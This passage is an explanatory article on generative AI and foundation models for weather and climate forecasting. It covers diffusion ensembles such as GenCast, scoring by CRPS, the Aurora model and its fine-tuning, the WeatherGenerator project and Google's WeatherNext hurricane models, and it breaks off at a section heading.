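# Generative AI and foundation models for weather and climate, and when their output can be trusted

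## How weather and climate are simulated, and what generative models do differently

Weather forecasting and climate science both use computer models of the atmosphere. For most of their history, these have been physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere step by step through time, a method also known as numerical weather prediction. Since about 2022, researchers have also developed neural networks that learn from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Some of these are generative models, which draw samples from a learned probability distribution, so repeated runs from the same input give different plausible outcomes. Some are foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. People have also begun to use large language models, which work mainly with text, to write forecasts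 and warnings.

The output of a generative model often looks just like real weather. How much weight it deserves in a decision, such as whether to evacuate a coast or how to price an insurance policy, depends instead on what the output is meant to represent and what people can check it against.

### From observations to an ensemble

A physics-based forecast begins with measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison for AI models, receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most come from satellites, which detect radiation rather than measuring temperature or humidity directly. The observations are unevenly spread and contain errors, so they cannot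 fill a global map on their own. According to its *Fact sheet* on data assimilation, ECMWF therefore takes a short forecast that started from the previous estimate and adjusts it, within the limits of physical laws, until it lies close to the new observations. The result, called the "analysis", is the starting state for the next forecast.

From there the model solves the equations of motion on a grid. The grid points of ECMWF's high-resolution model lie about 9 km apart. Clouds and turbulence are mostly smaller than that, so the model uses approximate formulas for their effect on temperature, moisture and wind.

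Forecasts contain errors in the starting state and in the formulas, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors grow into large ones. In physics-based models, they grow fastest at the smallest scales. An error in the position of a thunderstorm reaches its maximum size within hours and spreads to larger weather systems. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

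Forecast centres respond by running the model many times to produce an ensemble, in which each run is called a member. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting describes an ensemble of 51 members. The control starts from the best available data, and the other 50 have slight changes to the starting state and to the model. If 15 of 50 members predict heavy rain in a town, the simplest estimate of the probability of heavy rain there is 30%. ECMWF issued its first ensemble forecasts in 1992. Many AI papers also compare their models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. In May 2026, ECMWF removed the duplication between HRES and the ensemble's control (ECMWF, 2026).

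### Forecasts and projections

A weather forecast depends on the starting state, whose influence on daily weather mostly disappears after a few weeks. Climate models can still run for a century because they are used to estimate the statistics of weather rather than the weather on a particular day. For example, they can estimate how often Paris would have very hot days with a given amount of carbon dioxide in the air and a given sea temperature, although nobody can calculate whether it will rain there on 14 July 2080. The statistics depend much more on those conditions than on today's weather.

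In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition, reproduced in the scientific vocabulary Loterre, a climate projection is the simulated response of the climate system to a scenario of emissions, greenhouse gas concentrations and land use. The scenario rests on assumptions about society and technology that may not come true, so a projection describes what would happen if they did. Seasonal and decadal outlooks, which the California Public Utilities Commission's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* lists as climate predictions, fall between weather forecasts and climate projections. They start from the actual state of the climate system and try to estimate what will happen.

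A climate run for 2080 can produce a storm that looks exactly like one in a forecast for Thursday, but it does not predict that that storm will occur.

### Learning from reconstructed weather

Nearly all the AI models are trained on reanalysis, which ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis describes as "maps without gaps". A modern forecasting system reprocesses decades of old observations to produce a complete, consistent state of the atmosphere for every hour. Most AI models use the ERA5 reanalysis, which goes back to 1940 on a grid of about 31 km.

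Reanalysis is still partly a model product. For Storm Egon, which crossed the Channel in January 2017, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, gives a maximum gust of 32.7 metres per second in ERA5 and 38.7 in its successor, ERA6. The observed maximum was 40.6, so a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have been nearly 8 metres per second too low. Mukkavilli, Civitarese and colleagues (2023) write in *AI Foundation Models for Weather and Climate* that an ideal emulator of ERA5 reproduces it "along with all its biases". ERA6 should narrow some of these gaps, but ECMWF expects to publish the first parts only towards the end of 2027.

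Developers train the network on pairs of atmospheric states, one some hours after the other. The network predicts the later state from the earlier one, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the reanalysis, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. Developers repeat this hundreds of thousands of times or more. For a ten-day forecast, they feed each output back in as the next input. The process needs no equations of motion, but it needs a starting state, which for now still comes from data assimilation, as Dance (2025) notes of ECMWF's own AI model. ECMWF is also exploring forecasts made directly from observations.

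The early AI models mostly used squared error, or something close to it, as their loss function. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, with winds of 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10, so its squared error is 100, even though winds of 20 never occur in either town. In general, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. As the range of outcomes widens with lead time, the maps get smoother and the extremes fade. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, find this loss of fine detail when they compare ECMWF's squared-error model at one day and at ten days.

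This smoothing also makes AI ensembles overconfident when they are built in the obvious way, by perturbing the starting state of a deterministic model, which returns a single forecast for each input. The members are all smooth, so they resemble one another too closely.

### Drawing a sample by removing noise

Each run of a generative model produces one possible outcome, so a storm may be at A in one run and at B in the next. Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, also works this way for weather. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes Google DeepMind's version in enough detail to follow how it works.

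GenCast describes the global atmosphere with 84 maps on a quarter-degree grid, about 87 million numbers. In training, the developers take a real 12-hour change in the weather from ERA5, scaled to a typical size of 1, and add random noise to it. The noise level ranges from 0.02, which is hardly visible, to 88, which hides the weather completely. The network receives the noisy version, the noise level and the two preceding states of the atmosphere, and learns to recover the original change.

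To make a forecast, the procedure starts from pure noise at level 80. The network estimates the clean field that might lie under the noise. A numerical solver then moves the noisy field part of the way towards that estimate, which lowers the noise level, and the network estimates again. After 20 steps, which call the network 39 times, no noise is left. Adding the result to the current state gives the forecast for 12 hours ahead. That forecast becomes an input for the next 12 hours, which start from fresh noise, and 30 rounds make a 15-day forecast. Repeating the whole process with different noise produces another ensemble member.

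The network produces a forecast because it removes the noise conditional on the two preceding states. Without them, it would produce a realistic change in the weather that didn't belong to any particular day. Given other conditions, such as a coarse map, or a month and a pattern of sea temperature, a network can remove noise to generate other products.

GenCast's samples are sharp even though its network also trains on squared error, because each estimate averages only over the outcomes that fit the current noisy field. At the highest noise level, every outcome fits, so the estimate is close to the blurry mean. As the noise decreases, the partly formed field is already closer to A or to B, and fewer outcomes remain to average over, until there is practically only one.

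Price and colleagues show the effect for Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual samples are sharp, with about as much fine structure as ERA5, while the mean of 50 samples is as blurry as the output of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's earlier deterministic model. The samples made 15 days ahead are as sharp as those made one day ahead, although nobody can predict a typhoon's position that far in advance. A sample's sharpness therefore doesn't indicate whether it is accurate.

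Diffusion is slow compared with other neural network methods because each forecast step calls the network dozens of times. ECMWF's operational AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, instead adds random noise inside the network and is trained on a score for the whole ensemble, so each member needs only one call per step. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this approach also gave more accurate forecasts than diffusion in their tests, and that Google DeepMind has adopted it in its Functional Generative Network, the basis of its newer model WeatherNext 2.

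### Scoring a set of forecasts

We can't tell from a single outcome whether a 30% chance of rain was right, but over many forecasts we can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Users who weigh the cost of preparing against the loss from being unprepared need calibrated forecasts, because otherwise they can't take the percentage at face value.

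Forecasters commonly check an ensemble's spread in two ways. One compares the spread with the error of the ensemble mean, and on average the two should match. The other, the rank histogram, records where the actual outcome ranks among the members when they are sorted by value. In a good ensemble, every rank occurs equally often. If the outcome too often falls below the lowest member or above the highest, the spread is too narrow. On these checks, GenCast did about as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (the IFS ensemble) or better. When AIFS ENS became operational, its spread was too wide for a range of variables above the surface. Lang and Magnusson suspect this is because it uses starting perturbations sized for the larger errors of the physics-based model.

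Calibration alone is a low bar. A forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and of little use. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also takes account of how close the forecasts come. For members x and an outcome y it is

CRPS = mean|x_i − y| − ½ mean|x_i − x_j|

The first mean is over the members, and the second is over all ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. A lower score is better. For example, if four members forecast 30, 31, 33 and 34 °C and the outcome is 33 °C, the members miss by 3, 2, 0 and 1 °C, or 1.5 °C on average. The 16 pairs differ by 1.75 °C on average, so the score is 1.5 − 1.75/2 = 0.625 °C.

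For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error, so forecasting only the mean of the four members, 32 °C, would have scored 1. The ensemble gets credit for its spread, but only up to a point. With the same mean and four times the spread (24, 28, 36 and 40 °C), the score worsens to 2.5. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true distribution, so the CRPS can be used to train models as well as to evaluate them.

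The standard CRPS understates the spread of small ensembles because it pairs each member with itself. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by leaving those pairs out, which gives 0.333 in the example. But if all members but one match the outcome exactly, it doesn't penalize the last one, whatever its value. Lang and colleagues therefore trained AIFS ENS on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% standard CRPS.

By this measure the generative models do very well. On 2019 weather, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than the IFS ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. But the CRPS as normally used looks at one place and one variable at a time, so an ensemble could score well at every point and still produce maps that are unrealistic as a whole. Price and colleagues tested for this by scoring averages and maxima over regions from 120 km to 3,828 km wide, and GenCast still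 did better on about 98% of those targets. Their scorecard also measured GenCast against ERA5 and the IFS ensemble against ECMWF's own analysis, which is fair, but neither reference is a direct measurement. The choice of reference changed the result for AIFS ENS. At short lead times it looked worse than the IFS ensemble against ECMWF's analyses, but not against weather stations and balloons. For wind near the ground, the physics-based IFS ensemble scored better against stations.

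In the keynote *Generative Models for Climate Informatics* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Shakir Mohamed warned that a model can get better traditional scores without being a better model, for example by blurring its output to spread the uncertainty or by adding fine-grained noise. This is harder to do on several different scores at once.

### Good scores without the butterfly

High scores do not show that a model reproduces the physics. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI models smaller and smaller perturbations and found no sign of the very fast error growth that physics-based models show. This was true of deterministic networks and of a diffusion model similar to GenCast. They also trained networks to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. The backward model kept its skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1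 days for the forward model, even though this should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past.

Their explanation is that the training data leave out the small, fast processes in which errors grow very quickly. The network learns how those processes typically affect the large scales without reproducing their error growth, which is why it forecasts well. The clearest evidence comes from a toy system with 8 slow and 256 fast variables. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals had about one-seventh of the forecast error of networks trained on the full data, and only the second group showed anything like a butterfly effect. Pangu-Weather, a deterministic model by Huawei, fits the pattern. With 24-hour steps, its small errors grow slowly and its forecasts are skilful for 9.3 days, whereas with one-hour steps the errors grow fast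 and the skill lasts 2 days. This evidence is weaker because ten days take 240 one-hour steps, so the ordinary build-up of errors from step to step may account for part of the loss.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined GenCast, AIFS ENS and two other AI ensembles. At scales of thousands of kilometres, their spread grew much as it does in the IFS ensemble. At smaller scales, the three purely data-driven models had realistic amounts of kinetic energy but did not transfer it between scales as the atmosphere does. The study covers five days from a single starting date in June 2021, so its results are strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

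This may not matter much to someone using a forecast. If the spread matches the errors over thousands of past cases, the probabilities are usable however the model produces them. It matters more in conditions where nobody has measured the model's errors, because trust in the forecast would then have to rest on the physics.

### Four claims and what could check them

People who promote generative models for weather and climate tend to make several claims at once. In a 2024 article for a meteorological trade magazine, Roper reports most of them: larger ensembles at a fraction of the cost, synthetic satellite images, and an assistant that turns forecasts into advice. Each claim needs to be assessed separately, because evidence for one does little to support the others.

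Speed is the easiest advantage to establish. A 15-day GenCast forecast takes about 8 minutes on one specialised chip, and ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that an AIFS ENS forecast takes under a minute on a single graphics processor. This makes ensembles of thousands practical, which helps with rare events. If the model gives an event a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time, while an estimate from 1,000 members will usually fall within about half a percentage point of the model's probability. A larger ensemble doesn't correct the model's errors, so if the model makes the event too rare, the estimate will still be too low. Comparing forecast probabilities with what happened can reveal such errors, and for weather this can be done every day, within days of each forecast.

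Synthetic data are generated records that stand in for observations where the real record is short or missing. They are meant to have the right statistics, not to predict what will happen on a particular date. They are useful because rare events are often missing from short records. A flood with a return period of 100 years, meaning a 1% chance each year, has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in a 40-year record. A generator can turn those 40 years into 10,000, but anything it adds about the worst floods comes from the patterns it has learned and the assumptions in its design, not from new observations. To test a generator, researchers can hold back the records for some years or regions, generate synthetic versions, and compare the frequencies, the extremes and the way neighbouring places vary together. Where no record exists, they can't run this test, so trust in the data depends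 on an argument that what worked elsewhere will also work there.

A scenario is looser still, describing only something that could happen, such as a hurricane on a track that no hurricane has taken, or a heatwave in a warmer world. Emergency planners can use a scenario without knowing its probability, but it has to be physically possible. Researchers can check whether its winds and pressure are consistent, whether water is conserved, and whether a physics-based model produces something similar under the same conditions. Even a hundred scenarios can't be treated as an ensemble and used to estimate likelihood unless there is reason to think that the generator produces each kind of event as often as it would occur in nature.

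Language models can also put forecasts into plain language, which makes them easier to use but doesn't change how the atmosphere is simulated. Tomorrow.io, a weather company in Roper's article, uses them to condense its forecasts into instructions, such as to postpone a roofing job, and says it never lets them supply information themselves. An editor can catch hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, by checking every number and place name against the original forecast. A faithful summary will still repeat any errors in that forecast. Finding out whether people understand the message and act sensibly on it requires a trial with actual users.

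Weather forecasts and climate projections differ more in how soon they can be checked than in the technology behind them. A forecast for Thursday can be checked on Thursday, so a model that makes one every day soon has a long record. A projection for 2080 can't be checked until 2080, and even then the world will have followed only one path of emissions and produced one sequence of weather, which is very little evidence for testing a distribution. Until then, projections can only be tested indirectly, against past decades kept out of the training data, physics-based models that have errors of their own, and known physical laws.

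## Aurora, one pretrained model adapted to many tasks

Researchers hope that a foundation model that has learned how the atmosphere behaves will need only a little extra training for other tasks, such as forecasting air pollution or ocean waves. Aurora, which a team led by Microsoft researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, is the best-known attempt to build such a model.

The term "foundation model" comes from work on language and images. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, quote the usual definition: a model trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to many tasks. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, for instance when developers hide part of a map and train the network to fill it in. *Early warning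 of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* also describes foundation models this way. Aurora fits the description loosely at best, because it learned by forecasting, as most single-purpose weather models do. The documentation in Microsoft's *Aurora* gives a less strict definition, which requires only general training on a lot of data and then adaptation to specialised tasks with relatively little. Experiments can test whether that smaller amount of data is enough.

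Aurora's predecessors include ClimaX (2023), which was pretrained on several sets of climate simulations and fine-tuned on ERA5. Prithvi WxC, which IBM and NASA released in 2024, has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 160 variables, according to *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its training included filling in hidden regions.

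### Inside the network

Aurora has about 1.3 billion parameters. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours from now. On the quarter-degree grid, each state consists of 69 maps, none of which shows rain. Sixty-five maps cover five variables (temperature, humidity, two wind components and geopotential, which gives the height of a pressure level) at 13 levels, and the other four cover temperature, pressure and two wind components at the surface.

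An encoder cuts the maps into patches of 4 by 4 grid points, turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and condenses the 13 levels into three, with a fourth for the surface. The processor, a type of transformer, then calculates how the patches change over six hours. Finally, decoders turn the result back into weather maps. Each surface variable has its own decoder, a single layer that converts 1,024 numbers per patch into 16 grid values.

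The latent representation is the processor's output before decoding. It contains 1,024 numbers for each of 64,800 patches at each of four levels, or about 265 million numbers, nearly four times as many as the 69 maps contain. It has plenty of room for information that the maps don't show directly.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Aurora's developers pretrained it on more than a million hours (about 114 years) of data. The data came from ERA5, two climate models and archives of operational forecasts. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, lists both American and European forecasts among the sources. Pretraining took about two and a half weeks on 32 graphics processors.

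Much of the weather in Aurora's pretraining data is simulated and never happened. It is still useful, because a network learning how one state leads to the next needs consistent pairs of states, and a climate model can generate any number of them, including situations missing from the historical record. But those pairs follow the climate model's approximations, so the network learns these too.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and continues training on data for the new task. For a new variable, developers add an input and an output layer. They can update the whole network or use a cheaper method such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

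W′ = W + BA

B has far fewer columns than W, and A has far fewer rows. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it has about 1.05 million entries. If B has 60 columns and A has 60 rows, together they have only about 123,000. Aurora's developers used LoRA for the last stage of fine-tuning, in which the network learns to make longer forecasts from its own output.

### Four tasks and their baselines

Aurora's developers adapted the model to four tasks and counted the targets on which it beat an operational system. A target is, for example, one variable at one lead time.

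For air quality, the baseline was the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), which adds chemistry to ECMWF's physics-based model. After fine-tuning on CAMS data up to May 2022, Aurora made five-day forecasts for May to November 2022 and matched or beat CAMS on 74% of targets. This is the least secure of the four results. The test covers only about half a year and uses CAMS's own analysis as the reference. Where few measurements constrain that analysis, it stays close to what the CAMS model calculates, so a good score there shows that Aurora reproduces CAMS well but is weaker evidence that it predicts actual air quality.

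For ocean waves, the developers trained Aurora on ECMWF's wave analyses from 2016 to 2021 and tested it on 2022. Its ten-day forecasts matched or beat those of ECMWF's wave model on 86% of targets. For weather on a finer grid of 0.1 degrees (about 11 km), Aurora beat HRES on 92% of targets.

These two percentages probably overstate Aurora's advantage somewhat. The developers scored the forecasts by root-mean-square error, which favours smooth maps over the sharp ones that HRES produces. The mean of a physics-based ensemble is also smooth, so it is a fairer comparison on this measure, and Lehmann and colleagues use it as their physics-based reference. The percentages also don't show how much Aurora won or lost by, which matters to anyone deciding whether to switch systems.

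Smoothing is less of a problem when comparing tropical cyclone tracks, because the error is the distance between the storm's forecast and observed positions. Over 2022 and 2023, Aurora's forecasts up to five days ahead were more accurate than the official ones from seven forecasting centres on every target. For Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, Aurora predicted landfall in the northern Philippines four days ahead, when official forecasts had the storm passing near Taiwan. The developers chose that example afterwards, so the two-year average is much better evidence. All of these forecasts were retrospective, though, and they cover a storm's track but not its strength.

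A small team needed four to eight weeks to adapt Aurora to each task, whereas physics-based systems take years to develop. That is a large practical difference, even if Aurora's lead on some tasks shrinks under a stricter comparison.

### How much of this comes from pretraining

Aurora's good results after fine-tuning don't show that pretraining caused them, because Aurora is also a very large network. At quarter-degree resolution it beat GraphCast on most targets, but GraphCast has only about 37 million parameters and was trained on less data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model size from the effects of more data or of pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

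The developers tested some of these factors separately. Adding climate simulations and forecasts to ERA5 in pretraining reduced errors, including those for extreme values. Making the network ten times larger reduced the loss by about 5 or 6%. Both findings support using varied data and a larger network for general weather forecasting, but they don't show whether a wave or pollution forecast needs the pretraining. The cleanest test would be to train the same network from scratch only on the new task's data. Lehmann and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether the expensive pretraining "provides any additional benefit over a task-specific model".

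In their own experiment, they froze all 1.3 billion of Aurora's parameters and trained small decoders to read water-related variables from its latent representation. Aurora had never received these variables in pretraining. If a small decoder can recover them, the latent representation must already contain most of the necessary information. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole network, with the new variables as both inputs and outputs. They trained on data from 2002 to 2014 and tested six-hour forecasts throughout 2020.

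| New variable | Average error, frozen Aurora | Average error, full fine-tuning | Correlation, frozen | Correlation, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential evaporation | 0.040 mm | 0.019 mm | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Soil moisture | 0.015 m | 0.001 m | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Runoff | 0.005 mm | 0.003 mm | 0.420 | 0.559 |

Training the decoders took half as long as fine-tuning Aurora and used 35% less memory. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the latent representation captures real physical relationships, since the decoders do best on variables closely tied to those in pretraining. For example, potential evaporation, the amount of water that would evaporate if enough were available, depends mainly on temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine. Aurora takes three of these as inputs, and the frozen model with a decoder predicts potential evaporation well, although its average error is twice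 that of the fine-tuned model.

The soil moisture result is harder to interpret. The fully fine-tuned model receives the current soil moisture as an input, and soil moisture changes little in six hours, so the input already contains most of the answer. The frozen model's correlation of 0.969 could also mislead, because it measures agreement across the map. A decoder that had learned only that the Sahara is dry and the Amazon is wet would also get a high correlation, and Aurora's inputs include soil type, which could help it learn that pattern.

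All three targets in the table also come from ERA5, where a physics-based model calculates runoff and potential evaporation from formulas. The experiment therefore shows that Aurora's representation contains much of the information needed to reproduce the results of those formulas. Predicting measured river flow would be a harder test.

Other work suggests that adaptation takes more care than "minimal fine-tuning" implies. Cao and colleagues found that existing lightweight fine-tuning methods did significantly worse than fine-tuning the whole network on three weather tasks, including sharpening coarse global maps and forecasting regional rain. They argue that methods designed for text and photographs don't suit weather, where a change of resolution also changes which physical processes matter. Their own method, which selects which parameters to update for each task, matched full fine-tuning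 overall and beat it on regional rain.

New observations can also improve Aurora's forecasts. *Integrating GNSS-Derived Zenith Wet Delay into a Weather Foundation Model* (2026) gives Aurora a measure of moisture based on how much water vapour delays signals from navigation satellites, and reports better rain forecasts. The baseline has the same pretrained core and lacks only the moisture variable, so the improvement comes from the extra information, and pretraining only made the variable easy to add.

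### One forecast at a time

Aurora is deterministic, so a foundation model need not be generative. Its developers trained it to minimise absolute error, for which the best single forecast is the median of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit any of five towns, with winds of 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the others. Each town has an 80% chance of 10, so the median is 10 everywhere and the forecast shows no storm. Minimising squared error would give the mean, 14 in every town, which at least shows slightly stronger winds. A real forecast for tomorrow is much less uncertain than this, but the problem grows with lead time. A harbour master can't get the chance of six-metre waves next week from one Aurora forecast, however well the model scored in 2022.

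Developers can, however, build a generative model on top of Aurora. *FlowDA* (2026) adapts Aurora to data assimilation, the step that combines observations with a short forecast. FlowDA uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network learns to move a field step by step towards a realistic one. The lighter version trains 37 million parameters, under 3% of the full model's size.

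### New variables, new places and shared errors

The publicity for Aurora went well beyond the four tasks. University of Amsterdam's *Breakthrough AI model could transform how we prepare for natural disasters* (2025) suggests that future uses could include flood risk, the spread of wildfires and crop yields. Floods, however, depend heavily on runoff, the variable on which frozen Aurora did worst. Even full fine-tuning reached a correlation of only 0.559 for runoff six hours ahead. Skill does transfer to new variables, but how well it transfers varies so much that each variable needs its own test.

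Aurora's success with short archives is weak evidence that it will succeed in regions with few observations. Microsoft Research presents pretraining as a way to cope with scarce data, and gives forecasting at 0.1 degrees as an example. The archive at that resolution is short, but it covers the whole globe, with a value at every grid point. In a region with few weather stations and no radar, the gridded data themselves are less reliable, and fine-tuning on them can't supply measurements that were never made.

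Services that adapt the same network may also share its mistakes. If Aurora's core tended to move a certain kind of storm too slowly, the wave forecast, the dust forecast and the cyclone track could all be late together, and a forecaster might mistake their agreement for confirmation. Physics-based forecasting already has this weakness to some extent, because CAMS and ECMWF's wave model both depend on ECMWF's atmospheric model. The risk also depends on how developers adapt the network. Full fine-tuning can correct an inherited error if the new data reveal it. A decoder trained on a frozen core can learn to offset a consistent bias but can't recover information the core has lost, so the kind of adaptation that needs the least compute is also the most likely to preserve shared errors.

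This is still mostly an argument from how the models work. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare several models descended from Aurora with several trained independently, and check whether those in the first group fail on the same days more often. The fine-tuning studies compare average accuracy, which can't show this.

### WeatherGenerator

ERA5 is one source of shared error, and the European project WeatherGenerator aims to make models less dependent on it. According to ECMWF's *WeatherGenerator project aims to recast machine learning for Earth system modelling*, 16 organisations are taking part in the four-year project, which was due to start in February 2025. The project's website describes a single network for the entire Earth system "from minutes to decades", with uses from local forecasts to climate projections. Unlike Aurora, the network is meant to be generative.

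In *The WeatherGenerator*, a talk on behalf of the project, Luise (2026) argues that existing models cover only part of the atmosphere's "phase space", the set of all states it could be in. These models share ERA5's known biases and leave many other datasets unused, including some at higher resolution. The project therefore adds data from weather stations, satellites and simulations. The diagnosis is reasonable, but more data will fill the gaps only if they contain the missing states. Weather station data, for example, can correct the wind in ordinary storms but include no storm more violent than those already on record.

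The project is also trying a form of self-supervised training in which two copies of the network, called student and teacher, receive the same weather data with different parts hidden. The student learns to produce a representation similar to the teacher's, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. Ideally, a satellite image and station readings from the same moment would produce the same representation, and a decoder could then produce whichever variable a user needs. In one test, the team pretrained the network on ERA5 and decoded measurements from IASI, a satellite instrument that was not in the training data.

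In April 2026 the project had a working forecasting model, but the diffusion part that would make it generative was still in development. Luise described the self-supervised version as catching up with the forecasting model. Work was continuing in November, when the *WeatherGenerator* page on the code index Ecosyste.ms recorded new changes. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute is already applying the model to past weather. *Retrospective reconstruction of 40 years of atmospheric fields in Northern Europe* (Lussana, Myhre and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to reconstruct several decades, ideally the most recent 40 years. This is a good early use because researchers can withhold observations from some stations and check the reconstruction against them.

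Longer-range uses are harder to check. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) predicts that models like WeatherGenerator will let users interactively explore how a particular storm might unfold in a warmer climate. It also warns that it will be "almost impossible to quantify how reliable a signal is", because the training data mix observations, reanalyses and free-running simulations. If the network generates heavier rain in a warmer world, the extra rain could reflect a pattern in the observations or an assumption in one of the climate models, and the output would look the same in both cases. With a pure climate simulation, scientists at least know which model to examine.

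Pretraining on varied data helped Aurora, but it also makes it harder to trace where a result came from, which matters far more for climate projections than for daily forecasts. Luise told the workshop that there was "no guarantee" that one shared model would work better than several separate ones.

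## Google's generated hurricane forecasts in the 2025 and 2026 seasons

Aurora's developers tested its cyclone tracks on past storms. Google DeepMind's ensemble models have also forecast hurricanes in real time. On 12 June 2025 the company began publishing live cyclone forecasts on its Weather Lab website. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, began using them as guidance that season. There are now two seasons of forecasts, enough to compare them with the official ones and with the company's claims.

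### From GenCast to WeatherNext 3

GenCast, which makes each forecast by removing noise in many small steps, is the second of four generations of global model in Google's documentation.

| Model | Release | Method | Time step | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | November 2023 | deterministic network | 6 hours | 1 |
| GenCast | December 2024 | diffusion | 12 hours | 50 |
| WeatherNext 2 | June 2025 | Functional Generative Network | 6 hours | 64 |
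| WeatherNext 3 | August 2026 | Functional Generative Network | 1 hour | 64 |

By November 2025, Google was also using its WeatherNext technology for the weather forecasts in Search and on Pixel phones, according to *WeatherNext 2* (2025).

WeatherNext 3 starts a new forecast every hour from ECMWF's analysis and live images from geostationary satellites. It learned from weather-station readings to forecast temperature on a grid of about 5 km, and it forecasts surface wind and rain at about 10 km. Google reports that the model's rain forecasts have up to 50% lower error scores than those of physics-based models when measured against IMERG, NASA's satellite rainfall data. The model also trained on IMERG, so some of that advantage may come from learning IMERG's particular way of estimating rain.

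Most of the published hurricane evidence concerns WeatherNext Cyclones, a version of the WeatherNext 2 design that also learns from records of past storms.

### Ensemble members from 32 random numbers

Like ECMWF's AIFS ENS, a Functional Generative Network (FGN) produces an ensemble by adding random noise inside the network. The noise slightly changes the network's parameters for each member. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how. For every member and every six-hour step, the program draws 32 random numbers, ε. A learned matrix, Δ, turns them into a change in the parameters:

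θ = θ* + Δε

Here θ* stands for the parameters without noise. Each draw gives a slightly different network, which produces a slightly different forecast from the same starting weather. Forecast centres similarly vary the cloud and turbulence formulas in a physics-based ensemble, but in an FGN the training determines the variations. The developers also train four networks from different random starting points and take an equal share of ensemble members from each, to allow for uncertainty about the network.

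An FGN calls its network only once per step, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 calls, compared with 1,170 for GenCast. Each call takes more computation, because each FGN network has about 180 million parameters and GenCast has 57 million, but the forecast is still eight times faster, at just under a minute on one chip.

In training, the network makes two forecasts for each case, and the developers score them with the fair CRPS. With two forecasts, the score is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. If the temperature is 20 °C, forecasts of 18 and 25 score 0, and forecasts of 24 and 31 score 4. The score penalizes a distribution that is too wide, because the two forecasts are drawn from it independently and often land far away on the same side of the outcome.

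The developers compute this score for one variable at one place, then average over all variables and places, so it doesn't directly reward realistic maps. Suppose again that a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B. A program that tossed a separate coin for each town would give each the correct 50% chance and get the best possible expected score. But a quarter of its maps would show a storm in both towns, and another quarter would show a storm in neither.

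An FGN uses the same 32 random numbers to generate all 87 million values in its output, through parameters shared across the globe. A draw that changes the wind at one place therefore generally changes it at another too. Alet and colleagues speculate that, under this constraint, the easiest way for the model to get every place right is to learn how places vary together, but the constraint doesn't guarantee that it will.

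The tests support it, though. FGN scored better than GenCast on regional averages in 99.9% of cases and on regional maxima in 99%, even though GenCast trains on whole maps. It was also about 5% better on wind speed, which requires getting two wind components right together. FGN's larger size explains only part of its advantage, since a stripped-down version no larger than GenCast still beat GenCast on more than 90% of targets.

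The coherence fails in places. Some forecasts, most visibly those of humidity high in the atmosphere, show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the mesh on which the network does its calculations. Alet and colleagues think 32 numbers may be slightly too few, so that neighbouring points vary together more than they should. During development, one of the trained networks produced several unstable forecasts. The team found the problem by checking how much variation the maps contained at each scale, and trained a replacement.

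When the team submitted a paper on the cyclone version to *Nature*, one referee also doubted that training on single points would give coherent maps, and said that longer forecasts might drift away from realistic states (*Peer Review File*, 2026). The revisions mostly satisfied the referee.

### A storm too small for the grid

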